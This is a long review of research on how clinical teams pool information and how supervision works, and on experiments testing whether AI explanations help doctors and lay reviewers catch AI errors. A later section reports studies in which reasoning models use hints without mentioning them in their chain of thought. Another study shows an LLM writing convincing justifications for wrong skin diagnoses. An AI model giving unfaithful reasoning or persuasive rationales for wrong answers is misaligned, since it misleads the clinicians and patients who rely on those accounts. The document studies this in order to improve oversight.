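A consultant can use a warning sign to decide where to look, but sometimes the person giving the account has to report the decisive fact itself because nobody else knows it. Psychologists who study groups call a fact shared if every member knows it before the discussion, and unshared if only one does. The shadow on the chest X-ray is effectively shared, since anyone on the team can open the image, but the finding about the calf is unshared because only one member knows it.

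In an experiment, researchers can control who knows which facts before a discussion, which is hard to determine on a real ward. Larson, Christensen and colleagues (1996), in *Diagnosing groups*, gave teams of three physicians two hypothetical cases to diagnose. The researchers gave some of the information about each case to all three members and divided the rest among them. The teams were more likely to bring up shared facts than unshared ones, and they brought up the shared facts earlier.

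The experiment tested what is known as an information sampling model, and the basic idea needs only a little arithmetic. Suppose that anyone who knows a fact mentions it with probability *p*, independently of the others, and that *n* people know it. The chance that the fact comes up at all is

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

Suppose, for illustration, that each of three doctors independently has a 40% chance of mentioning any fact they know. A fact that only one doctor knows comes up 40% of the time, while a fact that all three know comes up 1 − 0.6³, or about 78% of the time. The shared fact is more likely to come up for any probability between 0 and 1. Nobody in this model is hiding the unshared fact or thinks it unimportant. It comes up less often because only one doctor can mention it.

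In *Diagnosing groups*, Larson, Christensen and colleagues (1998) used a similar design with three-physician teams to examine how the information a team discusses affects its diagnosis. Teams that pooled more of their unshared information made more accurate diagnoses overall. Pooling shared information made no such difference, presumably because every member already had it.

*Decision Making of Clinical Teams* (Christensen, Larson and colleagues, 2000) studied 24 teams that looked more like a hospital hierarchy. Each had a resident, an intern (a doctor in the first year after medical school) and a third-year medical student. Before the team met to discuss a patient, each member watched a different version of a videotaped interview with an actor playing that patient. Some information was in all three versions (shared), and some was in only one (unshared). In half the cases, the unshared information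 was crucial to the diagnosis, an arrangement known as a hidden profile. Teams mentioned shared information significantly more often than unshared information, and they gave wrong diagnoses significantly more often in the hidden-profile cases than in the others.

In the 1996 study, leaders repeated substantially more case information than the other members, and they repeated unshared facts at a steadily increasing rate as the discussion went on. In the 1998 study, leaders asked more questions than the other members throughout. They also repeated more shared information from the start, and over time they came to repeat more unshared information too. Larson and colleagues interpret this as a kind of information management, in which the leader keeps the group discussing facts it might otherwise drop.

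The results only partly support the conclusion that a good leader brings out unshared facts. In the 1998 study, repeating information affected the bias in the diagnoses but not their accuracy. Diagnoses tended to be more accurate when the unshared facts entered the discussion at all. Questions could plausibly help with that, since a question about the legs makes it far more likely that the person who saw them will speak. But the reported finding is that leaders ask more questions, not that their questions brought out the decisive facts.

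The three studies have several authors in common and similar designs, so they count for less than three independent replications would. The cases were hypothetical, the 24 teams in the 2000 study had been put together for the occasion, and a team that became suspicious couldn't walk down the corridor and examine the patient. The starting position was also different from a ward round. Every team member in the 2000 study had watched a version of the interview, whereas a consultant hearing about an overnight admission may not have met the patient at all. Almost everything the junior found at the bedside is then unshared, and a great deal depends on what she selects. If he has read the record beforehand, the experiments suggest that the two of them will tend to discuss what they have both read. (A later section covers experiments in which a team shares an AI system.)

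Colleagues can also be useful when they hold the same facts. In *Collaboration during the diagnostic decision-making process*, Kämmer, Ernst and colleagues had 109 fourth-year medical students, alone or in pairs, interpret test results such as X-rays and combine results that someone had already interpreted. Pairs did slightly better at both. The researchers suggest that partners correct each other's mistakes and know more between them. An earlier experiment by the same group, with 88 students and six simulated patients, found that pairs were more accurate than individuals although the information they gathered was no different.

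The participants in these studies were students working with equals, and the benefit in the newer study was small. Still, Kämmer and colleagues point out that in teaching hospitals, juniors usually gather and interpret the information alone, and the senior doctor joins them only when it is time to put it together. A misread X-ray may therefore reach the consultant as a finding that nobody has had the chance to correct.

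### Reasoning aloud

In *Explicit Reasoning, Confirmation Bias, and Illusory Transactive Memory* (Tschan, Semmer and colleagues, 2009), 20 groups of physicians had to diagnose and treat a patient together in a simulated emergency, whereas the teams described so far only talked. Some of the symptoms pointed to a plausible but wrong diagnosis. Six groups found the right diagnosis, eight found it with help, and six missed it.

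The researchers expected a group to do better if it considered more information, if its members made their reasoning explicit, and if they practiced "talking to the room", which means speaking so that everyone present can hear instead of addressing one person. Groups did do better when their members made their reasoning explicit and talked to the room, but the amount of information a group considered didn't predict whether it got the diagnosis right.

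This fits the earlier argument that a reason gives the listener something to check. If a doctor says that it must be pneumonia because the X-ray shows a shadow and the patient's legs are normal, a colleague who has seen that the legs are abnormal can correct her. That colleague is more likely to hear her if she speaks to the whole room.

In the simulation, physicians who read the patient's chart often failed to report pivotal information from it. The others knew that a colleague had read the chart, heard nothing alarming, and assumed that it contained nothing alarming. Groups normally save effort by letting each member remember part of what the group needs, which psychologists call transactive memory. Here the group believed that one member was keeping track of the chart, but in practice nobody was using what it contained.

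A consultant who hears nothing about a patient's legs may assume that someone examined them and found nothing wrong, which leaves him worse off than if he knew he had no information about them. The assumption is usually reasonable, and rounds would take too long without it. But it means that an omission can do more than fail to prompt a check; it can lead the consultant to skip one he would otherwise have made.

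Direct checks were also fallible. The wrong diagnosis implied that the patient's two lungs should sound different. In the simulation they sounded identical, but some physicians who listened to them heard a difference. This is confirmation bias, the tendency to perceive or interpret evidence in line with what one already believes. A consultant who examines the calf after hearing a confident account of pneumonia may perceive its signs less accurately than one who starts with an open mind, so the account can affect the result of a check as well as the decision to make one.

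The study included only 20 groups, and the researchers didn't assign any of them to reason aloud. Better doctors may both explain themselves more and make more correct diagnoses, in which case telling weaker groups to reason aloud would change little. Tschan and colleagues suggest that training physicians in explicit reasoning could improve diagnosis. A trial that randomised groups to such training would test whether reasoning aloud itself helps.

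### What juniors keep to themselves

All of this assumes that a junior will say what she knows if given the chance. That may be wrong in a steep hierarchy, where the senior person has much more status and can affect the junior's career. Morgan and colleagues made this point about harsh questioning, and interviews with trainees suggest that harshness is only one of the possible problems.

In *How supervisor trust affects early residents' learning and patient care*, Gin, Tsoi and colleagues (2021) asked 21 paediatric residents in San Francisco about their first year on the wards. Each resident described three cases: one in which a supervisor trusted them too little, one too much, and one about the right amount. When residents felt under-trusted, they described hierarchical, even dictatorial, relationships and one-way communication. When they felt over-trusted, they described poor or absent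 communication and barriers to asking for help. They described open and honest communication only in the cases where trust was about right.

The supervisors in these stories were mostly third-year residents, two years ahead of the people they supervised. A junior can evidently feel shut out even when the difference in rank is small.

*Supervised workplace learning in postgraduate training* reports that trainees also avoid asking for help because they worry about losing their supervisor's trust or damaging their reputation. The Saudi interviews suggest that this worry is justified. The resident who asked a second-year question lost standing for it, although the alternative was to treat a patient without knowing the answer. A supervisor who treats naive questions as warning signs gets useful information from the first few. After that, he may get fewer questions, and he can't easily tell whether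 the trainees know more or have become reluctant to ask.

Trainees judge supervisors as well. Sturman, Jorm and Parker (2020), in *With a grain of salt?*, held focus groups with Australian trainees in general practice and found that the supervisor's credibility was one influence on whether they sought help during a consultation. *How Trainees Come to Trust Supervisors in Workplace-Based Assessment* found that trainees who had come to trust a supervisor more deeply could put more effort into patients and learning, and less into managing the impression they made. It concludes that the behaviour a supervisor observes depends on what the supervisor invites.

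A junior's account can be polished, as an AI's can, so it does not reliably show her doubts. A trainee who speaks without hesitation may be sure, or may have decided not to look unsure in front of this particular consultant. The interviews are good evidence that this pressure exists but weak evidence of its size. They do not show how often trainees withhold a clinical fact, as opposed to a question or a worry, or how often patients suffer as a result.

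### When hospitals added supervision

*Effect of Increased Inpatient Attending Physician Supervision on Medical Errors* (Finn, Metlay and colleagues, 2018) tested whether more contact between supervisors and their teams reduces errors, as we would expect if supervisors learn so much from their teams. The nine-month randomised trial took place on the general medical service of a large American teaching hospital, with 22 attending physicians (the American equivalent of consultants) and 1,259 patients. Each attending provided both standard and increased supervision, in random order. Under increased supervision, the attending joined the team's morning work rounds on patients already in the hospital. Under standard supervision, the attending was available but did not join those rounds.

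| | Standard supervision | Increased supervision |
|---|---|---|
| Medical errors per 1,000 patient-days | 107.6 | 91.1 |
| 95% confidence interval | 85.8 to 133.7 | 76.9 to 104.0 |
| Mean time discussing established patients | 202 minutes | 202 minutes |
| Time interns spoke | 64 minutes | 55 minutes |
| Interns who felt efficient | 73% | 55% |
| Attendings who rated the quality of care highly | 80% | 100% |

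The error rate was about 15% lower with the attending present, but a difference of that size could easily be due to chance (*P* = 0.21). A rough calculation from the published figures gives a plausible range from about a third fewer errors to a tenth more. Because the trial can't exclude a reduction of a third, which would be well worth having, people who cite it as proof that closer supervision doesn't work go too far.

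The comparison was also narrower than it sounds. PSNet's *Effect of increased inpatient attending physician supervision on medical errors* (2019) explains that attendings in the standard arm still supervised new admissions directly and met the residents later in the day to discuss the other patients. Both arms therefore included the case presentation on admission and a daily conversation with the team. The trial tested the value of adding the attending's presence to these, so it provides little evidence about what would happen if the conversations got worse. Ciarkowski, a hospital physician who reviewed the trial, adds that it took place at a single centre whose programme emphasises residents' autonomy, so the result may not carry over to other centres.

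Interns spoke for nine minutes less when the attending was present, although discussions were equally long in both arms. The interns may have been deferring to the attending, or the attending may have used the time to teach. Nobody recorded whether anything important went unsaid. The attendings thought care was better when they took part, but the error rate doesn't firmly support that.

A French trial from the same year had a much clearer result. When planning the trial, Freund, Rousseau and colleagues (2015) noted in *Cross-checking to reduce adverse events resulting from medical errors* that emergency patients often see only one doctor, whereas patients elsewhere in a hospital benefit from handovers, ward rounds and staff meetings. The trial therefore introduced brief conversations between physicians. Three times a day, according to Becker's Hospital Review, one physician presented cases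 to another and received feedback. *Effect of Systematic Physician Cross-checking on Reducing Adverse Events* (2018) covered 1,680 patients in six emergency departments, half of them during periods of cross-checking. According to JournalFeed's *CHARMED RCT*, 54 of 840 patients (6.4%) had an adverse event with cross-checking and 90 of 840 (10.7%) without it. That is one adverse event avoided for every 24 patients.

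The two trials' findings are compatible. The first conversation about a patient may provide most of the benefit, and a senior doctor's presence at a further one may add little. Rank may also matter, because the French doctors were presenting to peers and had less reason to hide their doubts. Both explanations are guesses, because the trials differ in so many ways.

The French result is the best evidence here that spoken accounts protect patients, but it doesn't show how. The listener may have spotted mistakes. The presenting doctor may also have noticed her own mistake while putting the case into words, or prepared more carefully because she knew she would have to present. In the last two cases, the benefit comes from composing the account and would occur even if the listener learned nothing.

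Supervision doesn't entirely make up for inexperience. *Primary anesthesia provider characteristics and risk factors for intraoperative medication errors*, a retrospective study at one hospital, found medication errors in about 0.1% of operations. The risk was markedly higher when a resident or intern gave the anaesthetic under an attending's supervision than when an attending did it alone. Part of that difference could come from reporting, since a supervised case has an extra person who may notice and report a mistake. The hospital collected reports from several kinds of staff, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

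### Whether the warning signs are accurate

Supervisors act on hesitation, naive questions and overconfidence, but none of the studies above establishes how well those signs distinguish wrong plans from right ones. Kennedy and colleagues investigated which cues supervisors use, without an independent measure of whether the trainees deserved the trust they got. In the pooling experiments, the researchers knew the correct diagnosis and could score the teams against it, but no supervisor was listening to an account and deciding whether to check.

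There are reasons to doubt that supervisors weigh a trainee's confidence correctly. Gingerich et al. (2014) note that much of the criticism of medical education concerns the quality of supervisors' assessments of trainees during everyday clinical work. They discuss a trainee's overall performance rather than a single plan, but a supervisor who misjudges that performance will probably give the wrong weight to the trainee's confidence in a plan. A fluent speaker may also sound more trustworthy than an equally good doctor presenting in her second language. If supervisors react to that difference, they will use some of their checks on the wrong patients.

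Experience doesn't necessarily correct such mistakes. When a warning sign leads the consultant to examine a patient, he finds out the same morning whether it was justified. When a plan sounds fine and he leaves it alone, he may never hear that it was wrong, because the patient may recover anyway, move to another ward or come back weeks later under someone else's care. Over the years he gets far more chance to learn which of his worries were unnecessary than which confident accounts should have worried him.

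## Experiments on whether AI explanations help a reviewer catch errors

Experimenters choose the cases and know the right answers in advance, so they can always tell which confident answers were wrong, which a consultant on the ward cannot always do. Most of them study reviewers, people who judge AI outputs without colleagues to question. The experimenters look for overreliance, which means accepting a wrong output that the reviewer could have rejected.

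An AI explanation is useful to reviewers if it makes them less likely to accept wrong answers without making them less likely to accept right ones. It might instead make every answer more convincing. Average accuracy can hide the difference, because a reviewer who accepts every answer from a system that is right 90% of the time will also be right 90% of the time, but will catch no errors. The most useful experiments therefore report results separately for cases where the AI was right and cases where it was wrong.

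### Early results with crowd workers and clinicians

By 2021, several studies had found that people made better decisions when an AI system explained its recommendations. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, pointed out that in almost all of them the AI alone would have done even better. In one study, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 51% of the time alone and 75% with help. The AI was right 87% of the time, so anything that made those people agree with it more often would have raised their scores.

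Bansal and colleagues chose tasks that people and AI do about equally well. They recruited 1,626 online workers to judge whether beer or book reviews were positive, or to answer questions from the American law school admission test. About 100 people completed each version. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the law questions. Some workers saw only the AI's answer and its confidence. Others also saw an explanation, either highlighted words in the review or a short argument for the chosen answer.

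On the beer reviews, unaided workers were right 82% of the time. Workers who saw the AI's answer and confidence reached 89%, better than either the workers or the AI alone. Those who also saw highlighted words as an explanation reached 88%. Explanations made no significant difference to overall accuracy on the other tasks either. On the beer reviews and law questions, they raised accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong. On the book reviews, however, explanations improved performance on the AI's mistakes by 5%. Most of those mistakes were easy to see, which may have taught the workers to be wary.

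For the law questions, one of the researchers wrote a supporting argument for every possible answer, right or wrong, in the same tone and at the same length, so it isn't surprising that readers couldn't use the arguments to find the errors.

Bansal and colleagues also tried a version that explained the AI's second choice whenever its confidence was low. Workers agreed with the AI less often in those cases, as intended, but their overall accuracy didn't improve. They had become suspicious without knowing the right answer. They could only reread the same text, whereas a consultant in that position could examine the patient.

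Clinicians may behave differently from crowd workers judging beer reviews. In 2023 Sarah Jabbour and colleagues published an experiment in the medical journal JAMA with 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. Participants read about patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays, and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. The Hospitalist reports that 226 participants saw AI predictions with explanations and 231 saw predictions without them. According to Physician's Weekly, each participant first judged two cases without AI, to set a baseline, and then six with it. Three of the six predictions came from a standard model and three from a model the researchers had deliberately biased.

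Patient Safety Learning's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023) reports that accuracy rose by 4.4 percentage points with the standard model and its explanations and fell by 11.3 points with the biased one. Explanations didn't prevent the fall, although they contained evidence of the model's faults. University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes explanations that highlighted low bone density in patients over 80, which has nothing to do with why a patient can't breathe. A consultant would have stopped a junior doctor who gave that reason for diagnosing pneumonia, but clinicians may not have recognised a highlighted area of an X-ray as a reason at all.

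### Four formats for lay people and doctors

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, ran a much larger comparison, which *Nature Medicine* published in August 2026. They asked 623 lay people to look at photographs of skin and decide whether each showed a harmless mole or melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. Each person judged 12 photographs, and the AI was right about ten of them. The participants saw its answer in one of four formats:

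- the answer with the AI's confidence
- the same with a heat map, which colours the parts of the image that contributed most to the answer
- the same with similar images that carry the same diagnosis
- the same with an explanation in plain English

An image model chose each diagnosis, and a separate large language model then wrote a plain-English explanation to justify it. When the image model mistook a harmless mole for melanoma, the language model described signs of melanoma, such as "The shape of one half does not match the other half".

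The table gives the change in lay people's accuracy, in percentage points, compared with their answers without AI.

| Format | AI right | AI wrong | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer and confidence | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

There were only two possible answers, so a fall in accuracy when the AI was wrong means people moved towards its answer. Every format made people agree with the AI more often, whether it was right or wrong, and the written explanation had the largest effect in both cases. Its overall lead over the other formats could be due to chance, but when the AI was wrong, it lowered accuracy more than the bare answer did, and that difference was statistically significant.

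The format with the best average accuracy was the worst for catching errors, which was possible because the AI was right five times out of six. If the changes in the table held for a less accurate system, written explanations would give a higher average than bare answers as long as the AI was right more than about 58% of the time. A hospital that chose a format by average accuracy would pick the one with which reviewers miss the most AI errors.

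Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* reports that these readers found vague or generic explanations more convincing. When the AI's recommendation was wrong, the written explanation frequently made them more confident in the wrong answer, according to Digital Health Insights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026).

Xu and colleagues gave 153 primary care physicians a harder task: naming up to three possible diagnoses for each photograph, from a wide range of skin conditions, without a medical history or physical examination. Their first choice was right 11.5% of the time without AI, and 21.5 percentage points more often with it. The gain was 25.8 points with the bare answer and 17.7 with the written explanation, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When the AI was wrong, the physicians' accuracy hardly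 changed, whatever the format, and Xu and colleagues conclude that the physicians' expertise protected them.

This conclusion needs some care, because people who are right about one time in nine can't lose much accuracy. If the AI persuades a doctor to replace one wrong diagnosis with another, her score stays the same. The study's measure of deference has a similar problem. It counts participants as deferential if all their correct answers came on cases where the AI was also correct. Each physician saw two or three cases with a wrong AI answer. At an unaided success rate of 11.5%, about three in four physicians would get all of those cases wrong even without seeing the AI's answers.

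A comparison with 320 medical students is better evidence that expertise matters. The students did the same task as the physicians and relied on the AI more, whether or not it was right. Still, physicians were misled in other studies, including Jabbour's experiment. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), an online study of physicians, also reports false reliance in its title.

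Without AI, the physicians' confidence was almost unrelated to their accuracy (a correlation of 0.08). With written explanations, the correlation was 0.49, which would help a supervisor who treats hesitation as a warning sign. But Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, cite work by Cheatle and Banks in which handing medical diagnosis tasks to AI made people's confidence a worse guide to their accuracy.

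### Experiments in which explanations helped specialists

Specialists have sometimes done better with explanations than with only an answer. In *npj Digital Medicine*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) compared several ways for a language model to explain a diagnosis to a physician. They used radiology cases, and the participants included general and specialised radiologists. They report that physicians who read step-by-step reasoning did 7.2% better than those who saw only the answer, and 9.7% better than those who saw a differential diagnosis, a list of conditions that could explain the findings. They attribute the gain to physicians finding and correcting errors in the model's predictions.

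The differential diagnosis did surprisingly poorly, given that it supplies the rejected alternatives a pre-packaged output leaves out. A list of other conditions may not help much without the findings that would tell them apart. The consultant in the earlier example learned little from hearing that the junior had considered a clot, and more from her reason for rejecting it, which he could question.

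*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* reports a smaller gain. Its 76 dermatologists averaged 79.9% with the AI's predictions alone and 82.7% with explanations as well, on a measure that gives equal weight to finding melanomas and clearing harmless moles. With explanations, 34 of them improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. The higher average does not show whether the explanations helped them reject wrong predictions or led them to accept more of the right ones.

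### Whether the reader can check the answer

Fok and Weld, who had both worked on the experiments with Bansal, argue in *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets the reader check whether the answer is correct. This would explain why some explanations help and most don't. For improving decisions, it is largely irrelevant whether the explanation faithfully describes how the AI reached the answer.

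Their main example is a maze. An AI says there is a way through. Without an explanation, the reader must either trust it or solve the maze, which takes a long time. If the AI also draws the path, the reader can quickly check whether it crosses a wall. Many problems in computer science are likewise slow to solve and quick to check. With such problems, even an AI that is less accurate than the person can be useful, because the person can accept the answers that pass the check and work out the rest. The check can confirm that there is a way through but can't rule it out, because if the drawn path crosses a wall, there may be another that doesn't.

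Fok and Weld sorted 29 results from earlier experiments by whether the explanation let the person verify the AI's answer and whether the person and the AI together did better than either alone. In 24 cases, the explanation didn't allow verification. The pair failed to do better in 21 of these, and in the other three it did better but would have done just as well without the explanation. In the remaining five cases, the explanation allowed verification and the pair did better.

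The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld judged which explanations were verifiable after the results had been published. At least one entry is open to dispute, because they count a trivia quiz experiment by Feng and Boyd-Graber among their five successes, while Bansal and colleagues list it among the studies in which the AI would have done better alone.

#### A highlighted shadow and a quoted blood result

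Suppose a program examines the chest X-ray of the woman with suspected pneumonia and highlights the shadow in her right lung. The consultant can see the shadow himself. He wants to know whether it is an infection or an area of lung damaged by a clot. The program could have highlighted the same area for either, so he still has to interpret the X-ray and the rest of the case as he would have without the highlight. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review of research on such tools, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time alone and 87.7% with the AI's prediction. Adding highlighting to the prediction raised this to 88.5%, which wasn't a significant improvement.

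Suppose the program recommends a lower dose of a patient's antibiotic because her creatinine was 210 at four o'clock this morning. Creatinine is a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys are failing, and the hospital's dosing guide gives instructions for that level. The consultant can check the program's reason without knowing how the program works, by opening the laboratory system and seeing whether the number is there, is hers and is from today. If it belongs to another patient, or to an admission two years ago, he knows that the recommendation has no basis.

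The quoted result has the same limitation as the path through the maze. A reviewer can use it to confirm that something is in the record, but not that nothing else in the record matters. For example, if the drafted assessment linked to the patient's own words about her legs, the reviewer would find those words in the record, even though her left calf was swollen.

The doctor also has to open the link. Lack and colleagues cite research on the AI summaries in Google's search results, in which fewer than 1% of people clicked through to a source. They cite another study in which something that looked like an explanation increased trust even when its content was random. A quotation that nobody checks could therefore do more harm than no quotation. A doctor on a ward round has more at stake than someone searching the web, but less time. If each of 14 patients came with five quoted values, and each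 value took ten seconds to look up, checking them all would add almost 12 minutes to the round, about as long as the Qatari doctors spent with one patient.

#### How well the condition fits the results

Fok and Weld's condition explains the beer review results well. Highlighted words don't establish whether a review is positive, and a worker can read the whole review in a few seconds. The condition also fits Jabbour's experiment, in which highlighting an area of an X-ray didn't let clinicians verify a diagnosis. Fok and Weld allow that an explanation might also help by exposing an obviously bad reason, so that the reader disregards the answer. But clinicians in Jabbour's experiment did no better even when the explanation pointed to low bone density, which was an obviously bad reason for the diagnosis.

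The results for skin photographs suggest that whether readers can verify an answer depends on what they know. A dermatologist who reads that a mole has an irregular border can look at the border and disagree, while a lay person who reads the same description looks at the border and sees an irregularity. Fok and Weld anticipate this and treat verification as a matter of degree that depends partly on the reader.

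Spitzer's result fits Fok and Weld's condition less clearly. A chain of reasoning about a scan helped, even though it doesn't prove the diagnosis the way a line through a maze proves there is a path. Fok and Weld could reply that each step makes a claim about the image, which a radiologist can check separately. That may be true, but almost any explanation that turned out to help could be called verifiable afterwards. A fairer test would measure how long doctors take to check each explanation before anyone uses it in an experiment. If the condition is right, reviewers should catch the most errors with the explanations that are quickest to check.

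### Whether reasoning text shows what produced the answer

Reasoning text, also called chain of thought, resembles a junior doctor thinking aloud more closely than any heat map does. Lack and colleagues think this resemblance is a problem, though their paper presents an argument rather than an experiment. They argue that text that sets out assumptions, weighs them and revises them leads readers to treat the system as capable of judgement. That alone doesn't make readers defer to it, since people don't trust everyone who can think to calculate a drug dose. Readers defer when they also believe the system knows more than they do.

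In one study, AI explanations contradicted known medical facts. Some participants took this as evidence of the AI's superior knowledge, commenting that "the model must know something I don't". A consultant who heard a junior contradict the facts would take it as a warning sign.

The resemblance is more of a problem because reasoning text doesn't always show what led to the answer. Lack and colleagues note this, citing tests in *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), by the AI company Anthropic, and a study by Chua and Evans from the same year. The basic method is to add a hint to a question, such as a remark that an expert favours one of the answers, and see whether the model changes its answer to match. If it does, the hint must have had an effect, and the researchers check whether the reasoning text mentions it. In Anthropic's tests, the models often used a hint without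 mentioning it.

Something similar could easily happen in a hospital. Suppose the family doctor's referral letter for the breathless patient says "probably pneumonia". A model reads the letter along with everything else and settles on pneumonia because of it, but its reasoning text mentions only the fever and the X-ray. The consultant then believes that the family doctor and the model reached the diagnosis independently, and counts one opinion twice. He could find this out by running the model again without the letter, but nothing in the reasoning text gives him a reason to.

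The reasoning that users see may be further removed from whatever produced the answer. Some products hide the reasoning text or replace it with a summary from a smaller model, and others display only labels such as "analysing". A consultant who reads one of these summaries is getting a secondhand account of the reasoning.

Lack and colleagues point out that even when a model describes exactly how it reached a wrong answer, the reader may still accept it. They believe there is no evidence that explanations of this kind make people reject wrong outputs, and they want to discourage asking models to give users reasons at all.

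That goes too far if Spitzer's result holds up, because step-by-step reasoning did help physicians in that experiment, which the researchers attribute to the correction of errors. The two papers can be partly reconciled. A radiologist can check the text's claims against the scan regardless of how the model actually reached its answer. The danger that Lack and colleagues describe arises when readers take the text as proof of careful thinking and skip that check. Neither paper shows how often doctors in a hurry skip it.

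### Giving the facts without a recommendation

If recommendations sway people, software could instead organise the facts and leave the conclusion to the doctor. Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* with 35 surgeons, physicians and other clinicians from six American health systems. Participants heard reports of about 90 seconds on badly injured children, then had another 30 seconds to decide whether the child needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. The researchers based the 12 cases on real ones in which at least one of these decisions had been a close call.

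In some cases, a screen collected the vital signs and examination findings as the speaker mentioned them, and flagged abnormal ones. In others, the screen also recommended for or against each treatment after the report ended. In the remaining cases, participants had no screen. The screen didn't use a real AI, so the researchers could control its recommendations. They made nine of the 12 correct.

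| Comparison | Odds ratio for a correct decision | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Facts only, against no AI | 1.26 | 0.79 to 1.98 |
| Facts and recommendation, against no AI | 1.80 | 1.21 to 2.70 |
| Facts and recommendation, against facts only | 1.44 | 0.96 to 2.14 |

An odds ratio above 1 means correct decisions were more likely. Only the screen with recommendations was clearly better than no AI. The experiment was too small to determine whether that screen was better than the one with the facts alone. Neither screen slowed participants down.

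The recommendations may not have caused the improvement. Many participants chose their final answer while the report was still playing, before any recommendation appeared. Those early answers were right 64% of the time in cases that would later show a recommendation and 55% of the time in cases with facts only, although the two screens were identical up to that point. Some of this difference is expected, because the 64% figure excludes wrong early answers that participants later changed. But only 15 of the 408 decisions in the recommendation condition changed from wrong to right after a correct recommendation, so chance or the mix of cases may also have contributed.

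Overreliance was rare. In 71 decisions, a wrong recommendation appeared while participants were still working on the case, and in only two of these did they switch from a right answer to a wrong one. They ignored good advice more often. In 51 decisions, they had already chosen a wrong answer and kept it after seeing the correct recommendation.

### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

Most of those participants had made up their minds before they saw the software's recommendation. Some designers impose that order deliberately by making the reviewer commit to an answer, or at least wait, before the AI's recommendation appears. They hope that people who have done their own thinking will notice when the AI is wrong.

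Mastrianni and colleagues summarise earlier studies of such designs, which found that they can make people less likely to accept the AI's recommendations, whether right or wrong. The designs therefore reduce overreliance but lead people to reject some good advice. Users also rate them as less useful than ordinary systems. Whether the designs are worth using depends on how the AI's accuracy compares with the reviewer's, and on how much worse it is to act on a wrong recommendation than to reject a right one.

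Xu and colleagues tested the order directly with the skin photographs. Half of their participants diagnosed each photograph before seeing the AI's answer. The other half saw the AI's answer first and later reconsidered their decision with it hidden. Final accuracy did not differ between the two groups, for lay people or for physicians. Among physicians who got written explanations, the share counted as deferential was 19 percentage points higher when they saw the AI's answer first. Xu and colleagues call their findings clear evidence for having the person decide first, but the accuracy figures don't support so strong a claim, and the deference measure has the weakness described above.

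Time pressure complicates the choice of when to show people the AI's answer. Mastrianni and colleagues cite an experiment by Rastogi and co-authors in which people saw an AI prediction at the start of a task, and those with more time moved further away from wrong predictions. In another, by Cao and co-authors, people answered before seeing the AI's recommendation, and those with more time were more willing to switch to it. People in a hurry seem to stay close to whichever answer came first, so asking them to decide first may make them attached to their own answer instead of the AI's. A third experiment, by Swaroop and co-authors, found that people under time pressure worked faster when they saw the AI's answer first and were about as accurate. None of the participants in these three experiments were experts in the task.

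Xu and colleagues suggest that software could also ask easily swayed users how confident they are before they finalise a diagnosis, but they didn't test this. Mastrianni and colleagues mention a system that asked ophthalmologists to justify certain decisions, which the ophthalmologists disliked because it added steps to their work. There is some evidence for a gentler approach, which is to withhold the AI's recommendation. In an online experiment on nutrition, people who got only the AI's explanations learned more than people with no AI, whereas people who got a recommendation after deciding learned no more than those with no AI. If this also holds for medicine, it could matter for the training of junior doctors.

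### Why a lone reviewer is not a team

In all these experiments, the person making the decision saw the AI's output directly, whereas on the ward the junior doctor reads it first. If medical students rely on AI more than experienced physicians do, the explanation goes to the team member it is most likely to mislead. The consultant might have noticed that low bone density is no reason to diagnose pneumonia, but he will hear only that the software and the junior doctor both diagnosed pneumonia.

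Having people decide first could also help a team more than it helps a lone reviewer. If the junior writes down her own diagnosis before she opens the draft, the consultant can see where she changed her mind. The change would be a warning sign that doesn't depend on how she sounds when she presents the case. Xu and colleagues propose something similar, though nobody in their experiment had a colleague to ask. The system would request a second human opinion whenever the AI substantially alters someone's first assessment.

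A reviewer working alone also has no reputation to protect. In Mastrianni's study, participants worried that ignoring the AI's recommendation in practice could make teammates distrust them or have legal consequences. One surgical resident thought they "may be more afraid to go against what the AI says" in a real emergency. An anonymous online experiment leaves out that fear, so it may underestimate how often juniors would follow a wrong recommendation. It also leaves out the nurse or pharmacist who might have noticed the mistake. Colleagues could therefore increase or reduce overreliance, and experiments on individuals can't show which.

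## Experiments on teams that share an AI system

Researchers have run fewer experiments on whole teams than the phrase "human-AI teaming" suggests. For *Same Team Label, Different Evidence*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) read 86 papers from this field in full and recorded which people were studied in each. In 27, one person worked with an AI system, and in 23, several people worked together as peers. Only two were about oversight or governance.

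Of the 27 papers about one person and an AI, 14 described their results in team-level terms such as teamwork or coordination. In one of these, which had "human-AI collaboration" in its title, endoscopists reviewed videos of lesions with and without AI support. The study is useful evidence about how a doctor takes advice, but it doesn't show how doctors coordinate with each other. Someone collecting papers by title could easily count it as evidence about clinical teams.

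Shi and colleagues chose the 86 papers to cover a wide range of arrangements, so the counts don't show how common each arrangement is in the field. The arrangements were also hard to classify. One pair of coders agreed on nine of 16 papers and another pair on seven of 15, before a lead adjudicator settled the final codes, so other coders might well get different totals. The count of team-level terms comes from a keyword rule, which can't distinguish what a paper measured from what it only mentioned.

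### Who can see the output

Only 20 of the 86 papers specified who could see the AI's output. Most of the others established only that people could tell an AI was present. This is a serious gap for research on supervisors, because the same software can leave a consultant better or worse informed depending on who sees its output.

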